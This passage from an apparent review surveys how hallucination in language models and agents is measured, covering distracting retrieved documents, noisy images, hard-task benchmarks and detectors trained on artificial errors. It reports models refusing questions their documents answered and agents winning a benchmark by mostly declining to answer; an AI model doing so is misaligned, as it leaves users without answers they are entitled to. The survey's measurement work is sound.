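Simhi and colleagues searched two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for phrasing similar to their realistic prompts. They found messages such as "Hi, can you help me with some math?" People do write this way, but the search does not show how often, and the researchers did not check whether the chatbots hallucinated in those conversations.

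The researchers also asked four people to rate prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The researchers' own prompts averaged 2.6, compared with 3.6 for prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. But a neutral prompt can still be unusual. Most of the 56 realistic prompts paraphrase one carefully written instruction, and the set also includes the Alice–Bob story, which few users would write. The researchers call their reliance on induced errors a main limitation, because natural hallucinations may have other triggers.

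Rewording the question can bring a test closer to ordinary use. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that has been online for years. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the main subject without naming it. The models' average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

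Models may do better on the original questions than on the reworded ones because they have memorised the originals. A web search found much of the wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of a separate sample of 513 MMLU questions. If memorised wording raises the original score, the reworded questions are a better guide to ordinary use, where people do not phrase their questions like the exam. This resembles the earlier translation finding that small changes did the most damage to memorised training sentences.

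The size of the fall is uncertain. Qwen3-235B dropped from 83.3% to 69.8% on the paraphrases, but GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which may mean that the scoring program misread its answers. The paper's breakdown by subject also implies an average of 66.0% on the originals, not 61.5%. Some rewritten questions may have been harder, especially the indirect ones, where the model must first work out what the question is about. Because the test is multiple-choice, it measures wrong choices rather than invented answers.

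### Random documents and an apparent benefit

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search often returns passages that don't contain the answer. In an early test of this problem, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), models did worse as the amount of irrelevant text grew.

In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents could, surprisingly, improve accuracy, in some settings by as much as 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Powerless Noise* (2026) to find out why.

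Each prompt contained a question from Natural Questions and a Wikipedia passage with the answer. The researchers added either distracting passages, which rank high in a search for the question but lack the answer, or passages drawn at random from 21 million. The next table gives Llama 2's accuracy when the passage with the answer came just before the question.

| Passages added | Distracting | Random |
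|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| 14 | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| 18 | 37.9% | 56.2% |

Adding one random passage lowered accuracy, but adding 14 raised it slightly above the level with none. Accuracy also depended on the position of the passage containing the answer. When that passage came first, adding 18 random passages reduced accuracy to 34.7%.

The apparent benefit came mostly from the rules for answering. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain one, and the program cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many wrong outputs were unfinished sentences or unnecessary refusals. The problem was clearest with Llama 3. It scored 67.9% when 14 random passages were added to the right one, but 14.6% with the right passage alone, because nearly three quarters of its outputs were then placeholders,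 such as a row of underscores.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictions from the instruction. Llama 2's accuracy with the right passage alone rose from 60.9% (measured without the compression used in the table) to 81.3%. Adding 14 random passages now lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points in all five models tested. With a different instruction, one model, Qwen2.5, still gained about two points from the random passages.

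Accuracy in these tests measures hallucination only indirectly, because refusals and unfinished answers also count as errors. Part of the apparent effect of noise was therefore a change in how often the model produced a usable answer.

### Why similar documents mislead

A random passage is usually easy for a model to ignore because it has nothing to do with the question. A closely related passage is harder to ignore because it may contain a name or date that would fit as an answer but belongs to something else.

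Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model. They gave the model a question q and a single irrelevant passage p, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A value of 0.9 means the model has a 90% probability of answering anyway. It might answer correctly from memory, so the researchers use the measure only to compare passages for the same question.

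They then paired each irrelevant passage with one that contained the answer. Weakly distracting passages (below 0.2) lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 81.1% to 80.1%, while strongly distracting ones (above 0.8) lowered it to 75.2%. Across seven models, strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The smallest models lost the most, but larger models were also affected.

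One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The researchers added a passage in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written that many people wrongly associate the song with *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B nevertheless gave that film as its answer. When the added passage was instead about Willie Nelson's other songs, the model answered correctly.

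The passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others, but errors on known questions overlapped little between models. One possible reason is that every model sees the same wrong answer in a misleading passage, while an unhelpful introduction doesn't contain a wrong answer to repeat.

### Artificial passages compared with search results

Amiraz and colleagues also compared passages from a search system with passages that Claude wrote for the test. Claude wrote four kinds:

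- Related topic: for example, the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son in response to a question about Lincoln's own.
- Hypothetical: a situation in which the answer would be different.
- Negation: a wrong answer that the passage says is false.
- Uncertain: a wrong answer that the passage presents as only possible.

The search results were among the most distracting passages on all four question collections. The related-topic passages were among the least distracting, and of the artificial kinds, the uncertain ones distracted most on average. A plausible wrong answer therefore seems to matter more than similarity of subject, which is not enough on its own to mislead a model. A test that used only made-up passages on related topics could overstate how well models handle search results.

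Artificial passages were still useful, because for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting passage than the best search system did. They also allow tests on subjects where a small document collection has few near misses.

When the search improved, the irrelevant passages it still returned distracted models more. Those near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down. Re-ranking the results with a second program increased the effect, probably because a passage that two programs wrongly rank highly is also more likely to mislead the model. Tests that use a weak search system may therefore underestimate the harm each irrelevant passage does with a strong one, although a strong system should return fewer of them.

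To reduce the effect of such passages, the researchers also fine-tuned models on questions paired with the most distracting ones they could find. When no passage contained the answer, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 12.8% to 32.0%, while training on ordinary search results raised it only to about 20%. When a passage did contain the answer, accuracy was lower after training on the most distracting passages (59.8%) than after training on ordinary results (about 63%). The gains on questions without an answer passage also held when the test passages came from ordinary search, not just when they were artificial.

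These were real search results, but from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The web also contains outdated pages, copies of the same mistake and pages that contradict one another. Two tests from late 2026 approach this problem differently. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses passages that Mistral 7B writes in the style of an encyclopedia or news article, as well as passages borrowed from other questions. The borrowed passages are real text, but the researchers choose them without regard to topic, so most should be closer to random documents than to search results.

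*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) instead uses real web pages that either give an outdated answer or miss one requirement of the question. To find pages that miss a requirement, the search program changes one condition in the question, such as the place, period or group of people, and looks for pages that answer the altered question. For outdated pages, it uses the date on the page or in a news URL and ignores the date of a search engine's last visit. A page with an old URL but an updated, correct answer does not count as outdated.

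The documents in the test are realistic, but the mixture is not, because the program searches specifically for pages that are easy to mistake for an answer and for several independent pages that support the same wrong answer. An ordinary search might return one such page, several or none.

Contradictory documents also make scoring harder. For most of its question sets, *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts an output as correct if it contains any listed correct answer. For the RAMDocs set, the output must contain every correct answer and none of the listed wrong ones. An output that repeats both sides of a contradiction could pass the first rule and fail the second, so error rates from the two kinds of set are not comparable.

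### Disturbed pictures

*MUDDLE* (2026) extends the comparison of related and random distractors to whole documents that combine text with pictures, whereas earlier tests mostly used short text passages. The pictures are intact, and the model has to find the one relevant document among the others.

The benchmark Hallu-PI tests models on images with added noise, blur or simulated weather. It also crops images, joins several together or pairs them with misleading questions. Some of these changes occur in real use, since users do send blurred and cropped photographs. But the strength of the blur matters as much as the type, so a result for heavily blurred pictures can't be applied to a service that mostly receives sharp ones.

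Heavy blur can also remove the detail needed to answer the question. The best response would then be for the model to say that it can't tell, but a fall in accuracy would not distinguish a model that does this from one that invents an answer.

Visual contrastive decoding, a technique from 2023, uses image noise to reduce hallucination. A vision-language model may describe what pictures usually show instead of what this one shows, much as a translation model can continue from its own earlier words without using the source. If noise hides the picture, mainly the habitual answer remains. The method therefore runs the model on both the clear and the noisy picture, and scores each possible next token y as

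s(y) = (1 + α) × ℓ(y | clear picture) − α × ℓ(y | noisy picture),

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the token and α controls how much the noisy result counts.

Suppose a picture shows a black banana. With the clear picture, the model gives "yellow" a score of 2.0 and "black" 1.8. With the noisy picture, "yellow" stays at 2.0 but "black" falls to 0.5. If α is 1, the new scores are 2.0 for "yellow" and 3.1 for "black", so the model correctly picks "black". The method considers only tokens that were already fairly probable with the clear picture, because the subtraction could otherwise favour nonsense.

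The noise here does not have to resemble anything users produce, because it only has to reveal what the model would write without seeing the picture properly. Tests on undamaged pictures are needed to show whether the remedy works in ordinary use.

### Choosing the questions on which agents fail

Researchers can also raise the hallucination rate by selecting difficult questions, without disturbing the input. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this for deep research agents, which plan a series of web searches, read the results and write a report. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, contains 100 tasks.

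They began with 322 tasks from three existing benchmarks and had two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, attempt all of them. They scored each attempt for four types of failure:

- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that no retrieved document supports, or cites a document that does not support it.
- Noise-induced: the agent finds relevant evidence but neglects it.
- Intent: the agent misreads the request or ignores part of it.
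- Propagation: a later step builds on an earlier hallucination.

The researchers averaged the four scores and kept the 25 tasks from each source on which the two agents had done worst, 75 in all. This doesn't select purely for hallucination in the usual sense, since an agent can neglect a useful document or forget a requirement without inventing anything.

The test also includes 25 tasks that have no answer. Each was made by changing a detail in a solvable task, such as a date or a person's attribute, so that nothing could meet all the conditions. Each took about half an hour to check by hand.

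Six other agents then attempted the 100 tasks. The share of claims that no retrieved document supported ranged from 9.8% for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. These figures include claims made during the research and in the final report. The share of claims with a wrong citation ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI's agent to 21.4% for Salesforce's.

An automatic system checked the claims. It was right on 95.2% of claims in a general fact-checking collection and 87.3% in a scientific one. The researchers also reviewed 20 complete attempts by hand, but they used what they found to improve the checker, so the good final agreement may overstate its accuracy.

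### From hard tasks to ordinary ones

None of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use. Suppose the selected tasks make up a share s of the original pool. If every task produces about the same number of claims, the rate for the whole pool is

r(pool) = s × r(selected) + (1 − s) × r(rejected).

The final benchmark kept 75 of the 322 tasks in the pool, or 23%. If an agent invented 12% of its claims on the selected tasks and 4% on the rejected ones, its rate for the whole pool would be about 5.9%. But Zhan and colleagues report the six agents' results only for the final benchmark, so the rate on the rejected tasks is unknown.

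Even the rate for the whole pool would not match the rate in ordinary use, because all the candidates came from benchmarks, including BrowseComp, which consists of especially challenging searches. Selection also changed the mix of subjects, since 75% of the candidates in geography and environment were kept, a much larger share than in science and technology. Measuring the rate in ordinary use would require queries not selected for difficulty.

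Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that two different initial agents could have produced a different set of tasks. It was sensible to test other agents on these tasks, since the initial two would have looked worse than they are. An agent that shares their weaknesses may still be at a disadvantage.

Some findings about the causes of hallucination may carry over to real use better than the measured rates. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the research. The agents also made less use of documents they found late, even when those were more relevant. In a check on 20 tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside the Salesforce agent barely changed these patterns. However, less than 2% of steps in every agent measured built directly on earlier hallucinations. The tests also don't show whether the same patterns occur on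 easy tasks.

Every agent faced the same tasks, so the benchmark can be used to rank them on hard cases, but the ranking depends on the mixture of tasks. Half of the tasks require a short answer, and for half of those the correct response is to report that there is no answer. Zhan and colleagues ran each task twice and counted it as correct if either attempt succeeded. The last column of the table gives the overall score recalculated for a mixture in which only 5% of the tasks have no answer.

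| Agent | Correct, answerable | Correct, no answer exists | Overall, half without an answer | Overall, 5% without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 40% | 4% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 36% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 24% | 17% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 6% | 11% |

Salesforce's agent ranks first on the benchmark's own mix of tasks because it usually reported that there was no answer, even though it solved none of the answerable tasks. OpenAI's agent scores higher than Salesforce's when fewer than 35% of the tasks are unanswerable. Each group has only 25 tasks, so an agent that scored 0% could have a true success rate of up to about 14%, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the reversal between these two agents.

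## Whether detectors built on artificial hallucinations catch real ones

Language models write far more text than people can check, so researchers and companies use automatic detectors to look for hallucinations. To train a detector, set its threshold or measure how well it works, they need examples of hallucinations, and many of those examples are artificial. In translation, the best detector on artificial hallucinations was not the best on natural ones. For language models, whether a detector that does well on artificial hallucinations also catches real ones depends partly on how it works.

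### Judges, repeated answers and probes

One common detector is a judge, a second language model that takes the question, the answer and any source documents and checks whether the documents support the answer. The judge in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits the answer into claims and uses the share that are unsupported as its score. A judge doesn't need access to the tested model's internals, but it can make mistakes of its own.

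Other detectors put the same question to the model several times. Invented details should vary between answers, while facts the model knows should stay the same. SelfCheckGPT measures how far the repeated answers contradict the one under test. Semantic entropy instead groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If five answers all name the same city, H is 0. If three name one city and the other two each name a different one, H is about 0.95.

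This approach misses errors that the model repeats every time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) traces some of these errors to misleading associations in the training text, which can make a model confidently and consistently wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. For a hidden state h, a simple probe calculates

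P(hallucination) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Probes are cheap to run, but what they learn depends entirely on the examples.

### The case for artificial examples

*RAGTruth* (2024) introduced a dataset of natural hallucinations, which language models produced while working from documents. Annotators marked them word by word. Other datasets contain errors that researchers deliberately provoked or created. Belikova and Rykov give the examples of PsiloQA, which withholds the text a model needs to answer, and HaluEval, which consists of wrong answers that a model was instructed to write.

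Besides being rare, natural hallucinations are unpredictable, vary between models and are expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out. Inserting artificial errors avoids this labelling and lets researchers balance the types of error. Researchers can also generate fresh examples, which are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data.

Labelling errors are a serious problem. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators in two rounds to label TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on documents. Individual annotators were still right only about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. Labels for artificial errors can also be wrong, because a model told to hallucinate may write a correct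 answer, and the supposedly correct examples may contain real hallucinations.

Belikova and Rykov argue that detectors that perform well on synthetic data may not perform well on natural errors, because the way a dataset is built determines which errors it contains. They did not test this by comparing detector scores on synthetic, semi-natural and natural data.

### The same detectors on prompted and natural errors

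Chen and colleagues did compare detectors on both kinds of data. They used HaluEval's prompted errors and the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall r:

F1 = 2Pr / (P + r).

Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a detector, scored 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 0.825, 0.617 and 0.694. Both seem to do much worse on the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ than on the artificial ones in HaluEval.

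But F1 also falls when hallucinations are rarer. They made up half of the HaluEval test set, about 35% of the one for TRIVIA+ and about 18% of the one for RAGTruth. Turning the precision formula around gives the false-positive rate,

f = r × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π),

where π is the prevalence, which follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The table gives recall and then the false-positive rate, neither of which depends directly on prevalence.

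| Detector | HaluEval, prompted | RAGTruth, natural | TRIVIA+, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 99%, 0.1% | 70%, 9% | 77%, 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 87%, 24% | 86%, 20% | 82%, 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86%, 12% | 92%, 73% | 73%, 23% |

The judge distinguished natural errors from sound answers almost as well as it distinguished prompted errors from them, so its F1 fell mostly because natural errors were less common. The fine-tuned detector became much less accurate, and almost none of that drop was due to the lower prevalence of errors.

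Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral detector separately for each collection, so its results don't show how well a detector trained on artificial errors catches real ones. They do show that HaluEval's errors are unusually easy to learn to recognise. Document length explains only part of the difference. On TRIVIA+, the detector's F1 was 0.504 for documents over 5,000 characters and still only 0.725 for those under 1,000.

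TRIVIA+ is also not a random sample of ordinary errors. To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. That selection makes the data at least partly semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's definition. However, the researchers found that detectors performed similarly on answers with more and less overlap.

### Shortcuts in the examples

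A classifier learns whatever best separates its training examples, even if that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose one language model writes all the false answers and people write all the true ones. The false answers may be longer or use particular phrases, and the classifier can learn to recognise the writer instead of the error. This is called shortcut learning. A detector trained this way can do very well on new examples made the same way and still fail on real hallucinations.

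*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections to look for such shortcuts. In four of these, including HaluEval, the prompts contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A control that compared only the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers, without using a model's internal state, had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where guessing would score 0.50. The control needs the reference answer, so it could not serve as a detector in practice. Its score shows that the wording differs, but not that a given probe relies on the difference.

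A second experiment provides more direct evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, with no answers in the prompt, the score fell to 0.62.

Datasets of natural errors can also contain shortcuts, such as a link between the type of task and the rate of hallucination. RAGTruth covers question answering, summarisation and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured data into prose. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text outputs contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else.

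If the three tasks were equally common, data-to-text writing would supply about 47% of the hallucinated outputs but only 12% of the sound ones. A rule that flags every data-to-text output would then have an AUC of about 0.67 without checking for errors. This follows from the AUC formula for a yes-or-no rule, (1 + r − f)/2, where r is the share of hallucinated outputs flagged and f is the share of sound outputs flagged. On the actual test set, the rule scored 0.71. A probe could easily learn the same rule, because the data-to-text prompts contain a distinctive data format, which a simple classifier recognised perfectly from Llama 2's hidden states.

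The next table gives AUC scores for Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP is a leading method that measures how much a model relies on the supplied text and on its own memory. The last column shows scores for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | All RAGTruth tasks | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
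| Flag all data-to-text output | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Every detector scored higher on the mixture than on any single task, so part of each overall score came from telling the tasks apart. The linear probe still found some signal within each task, but that signal did not carry over to SQuAD, where every method was close to chance. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with naive rules and simple probes, and testing it on a dataset other than the one used for training or tuning.

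### Where the two studies of probes disagree

DRIFT reads a model's hidden states at four depths in the upper part of the network. For each pair of depths a and b, it records

[h_b − h_a, cos(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b − h_a‖],

which is how the state changed, how similar its direction remained and how large the change was. A linear classifier is then trained on all six pairs. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report these AUC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

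| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI, another probe | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Variation in hidden states between samples | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wording alone | 0.98 | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established methods perform near chance once the shortcuts are controlled for, with SAPLMA and DRIFT as the consistent exceptions. Both did well on HaluBench, a collection of answers to questions from several fields, but HaMI was nearly as good there, and the wording control's 0.77 suggests that HaluBench also contains shortcuts. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA and DRIFT were at chance. The researchers state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their results include the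 0.78 above and a 0.39 for another probe.

The two studies disagree most clearly about SAPLMA on RAGTruth, where Dubanowska and colleagues measured 0.75 and Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 0.46. The mix of tasks may explain much of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 500 RAGTruth examples as news and question answering. If they left out data-to-text writing, SAPLMA could not raise its score by recognising that high-risk task. Its scores within single tasks, 0.55 to 0.60, are much closer to 0.46.

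The choice of model may matter too. RAGTruth's answers came from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so Llama 3.3 was probably processing text that other models had written. Belikova and Rykov recommend that researchers report such substitutions, because they change the signal the detector receives.

DRIFT's 0.91 comes from training and testing on the same collection, so the studies also disagree less than they seem to about whether probes generalise. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one collection and tested it on another, their results mostly resembled those of Dubanowska and colleagues. Trained on HaluEval, it scored 0.73 on HaluBench but 0.51 on RAGTruth. Trained on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinations.

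### Thresholds moved between domains

A detector that ranks answers well still needs a threshold above which it flags them. Cherif tested how well thresholds transfer, using four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and 50 questions from each of three collections. The models hallucinated on 186 of 200 answers (93%) to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on 5 of 200 (2.5%) to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

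Cherif chose thresholds that gave the best F1 in one domain and applied them in another. Averaged over six detectors, thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA gave an F1 of 0.85 there and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the detectors became worse at recognising errors, because F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that always caught 77% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 60% of sound answers would score 0.85 if 93% of answers were hallucinations and 0.06 if 2.5% were. Even 0.85 is not a good result on TruthfulQA, where flagging every answer would score 0.96.

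Measured by AUC, which does not depend on how common hallucinations are, detection was no harder on ARC-Challenge than on TruthfulQA. A detector that prompts the model to rate its own answer had an AUC of 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.72 on ARC-Challenge, but this comparison is weak because the ARC-Challenge set contained only five hallucinations. A user who knows how common hallucinations are in new data can adjust the detector's threshold, but may need a different detector if the errors themselves have changed.

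Cherif also found that three of the six detectors tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. Semantic entropy did this because the small models often repeated a common misconception but phrased correct answers in varied ways. Cherif reversed these scores before reporting the results. Someone without labelled examples from the new setting would not know to do this.

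### Injected errors and a live financial service

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the errors they had injected into *K-FinHallu*, a benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, with ones that arose naturally. GPT-4o first wrote conversations based on real financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted small errors, such as a wrong number or a different type of loan. The test set contains 404 sound examples and 404 with an error.

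The design keeps detectors from using some shortcuts. The inserted errors change only a few words, so the answer's length and style stay almost the same. In some examples, the researchers leave the answer unchanged and replace the documents with similar ones that do not support it.

GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the injected errors. After fine-tuning, the much smaller Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 on a four-way classification of answers and refusals (89.6% against 85.5%). But GPT-4o had injected all the errors in Qwen3-8B's training data and half of those in the test set, so Qwen3-8B may have learned some patterns particular to GPT-4o's errors.

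To see what hallucinations occur without injection, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the 404 sound examples. GPT-5-mini classed 282 of the 808 responses as hallucinations. Most of these were refusals to answer questions that the documents did answer, which are not usually called hallucinations. Only 35 responses had an error in their content. The researchers also examined a live financial service, where experts confirmed 224 hallucinations.

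| Type of error | Injected (404) | Free generation (282) | Live service (224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or earlier conversation | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Adds an unsupported detail or opinion | 19% | 5% | 37% |
| Does not address the question | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| Answers when the documents lack the answer | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Refuses when the documents have the answer | 13% | 67% | 5% |

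The live figures come from 2,265 responses, 960 of which human assessors had flagged for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed just over half as hallucinations. From this, Cho and colleagues estimate a hallucination rate of 21.9% for the whole service. Their estimate assumes that the inspected errors were typical and that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations.

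All five error types occurred in real use, which supports the benchmark's categories. Their proportions differed from the benchmark's, but this may not matter much for detection. Weighting GPT-5's recall for each type by how often that type occurred in real use gives about 76%, almost the same as on the test set. But this assumes that real errors of each type are as easy to find as injected ones. The researchers report detector scores only for injected errors, so their comparison doesn't test that assumption.

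The results also give a reason to doubt that detection rates on inserted errors carry over to genuine ones. GPT-5 caught 82% of the answers that GPT-4o had altered to miss the question, but only 41% of those that Gemini had altered. GPT-4o usually changed the topic openly, while Gemini used related information from the same document. In one answer to a question about when a monitoring scheme would begin, for example, Gemini gave the date the regulation took effect. If changing the model that inserts the errors can halve recall, replacing inserted errors with genuine ones could have a similar effect.

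### Labels and scores that mislead

A detector can look better than it is when a language model supplies the labels, as GPT-5-mini did for the free responses. Chen and colleagues measured this by scoring detectors against labels from a language model judge that was right about 75% of the time. A version of the judge with three solved examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against these labels, but 0.69 against human ones. The higher score mostly measured agreement between two similar judges.

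Wrong labels in the training data did less damage. With about 15% of labels wrong, the fine-tuned detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.638. Labels flipped at random did about as much harm as realistic labelling mistakes, though Chen and colleagues emphasise the harm from the realistic ones.

The choice of detector also affects which data look difficult. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors against existing labels on HaluEval, which contains artificial hallucinations, and on Begin, a collection of real model responses in conversations. Critic, a classifier trained on conversations, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three parts of Begin but only 0.49 on HaluEval's conversations, where guessing would score at least 0.50. A measure of how closely an answer's meaning matches its source did better on the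 artificial errors, scoring 0.83 on HaluEval's questions and between 0.43 and 0.70 on Begin.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agreed best with people, averaging 0.74. Its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 and were steadier than Critic's. However, they scored GPT-4 and Critic with a form of F1 and the other detectors with the area under a precision–recall curve, so the two groups' averages are not strictly comparable. Two detectors appeared to do well on parts of Begin only because they flagged everything and most of the responses there were hallucinations.

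Natural errors are especially hard to score when a detector has to mark the exact words that are wrong, because people often disagree about where a natural error starts and stops, while the boundaries of an inserted error are known. Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on 154 outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a collection that keeps each annotator's markings. They treated one annotator as the detector and scored that person against the majority of the others. Requiring identical boundaries gave an F1 of 0.29, while counting overlapping characters gave 0.65. A detector could therefore score much lower on natural errors than on inserted ones only because the correct boundaries are less certain.

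### Direct tests of transfer

The most direct test is to train a detector only on artificial errors and then run it on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) did this with reviews of scientific papers. It trained Qwen3-32B on reviews with inserted errors, then ran the model on 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 conference. Annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations in those reviews, and the model caught all of them.

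The detector's recall on real hallucinations is good evidence of transfer, although with only 20 cases the true recall could be as low as about 83%. The detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or roughly 250, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. A user would have to check about 13 or 14 flagged reviews to find each real hallucination. The detector does not seem to have relied heavily on patterns specific to the model that inserted the errors. When other models inserted them, its F1 for deciding whether a review contained a hallucination changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

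Results from image restoration, where a network reconstructs a clear picture from a poor measurement, suggest why some detectors lose accuracy on real errors. *HalluGen* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on synthetic errors had an AUC of 0.91 on synthetic errors that conflicted with the measurement, 0.77 on synthetic errors that were consistent with it, and 0.73 on real errors. The score on real errors was only slightly below the score on the harder synthetic ones, but a test using only obvious conflicts would have given a much higher score than the detector achieved in practice.

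*OptArgus* (2026) describes a broader test for systems that turn a written problem into a mathematical model and solve it. The researchers test the same detector on clean examples, inserted errors and natural errors, and experts judge 484 outputs from each system. They also count how often a system gets the right final number from a faulty model, which checking only the answer would miss.

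## Estimating how often a system in use hallucinates

A stress test gives the hallucination rate under one condition, such as silence, misspelling or a misleading document. A system in use meets many conditions, and its overall rate is

R = Σᵢ wᵢ × hᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of requests that fall under condition i and hᵢ is the hallucination rate within it. The conditions must not overlap, and the shares must add up to 1.

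Suppose a company tests its support chatbot on documents that contradict one another, and the chatbot hallucinates in 60% of its answers. If 0.5% of real requests bring up such documents, those requests add 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, to the overall hallucination rate. If the rate on all other requests is 1%, the overall rate is about 1.3%. Despite the 60% rate in testing, contradictory documents add little to the overall rate, though they still account for nearly a quarter of all hallucinations.

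The calculation can go wrong if the company doesn't know how often the condition occurs. Contradictory documents contribute 0.03 percentage points to the estimate if they turn up in 0.05% of requests, and 3 points if they turn up in 5%. The stress test can't narrow that range, because it doesn't measure how often such documents turn up in real requests.

The 60% may also be wrong for real contradictions. Perhaps the testers wrote documents that flatly disagree, while the real ones are mostly dated old and new versions of the same policy. If the chatbot hallucinates on only 10% of those, the contribution falls to 0.05 points. The error can go in either direction. Heavy random misspelling harmed translations more than realistic typing errors did, but real search results misled language models more than most passages written to mislead them.

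### Hallucinations in real conversations

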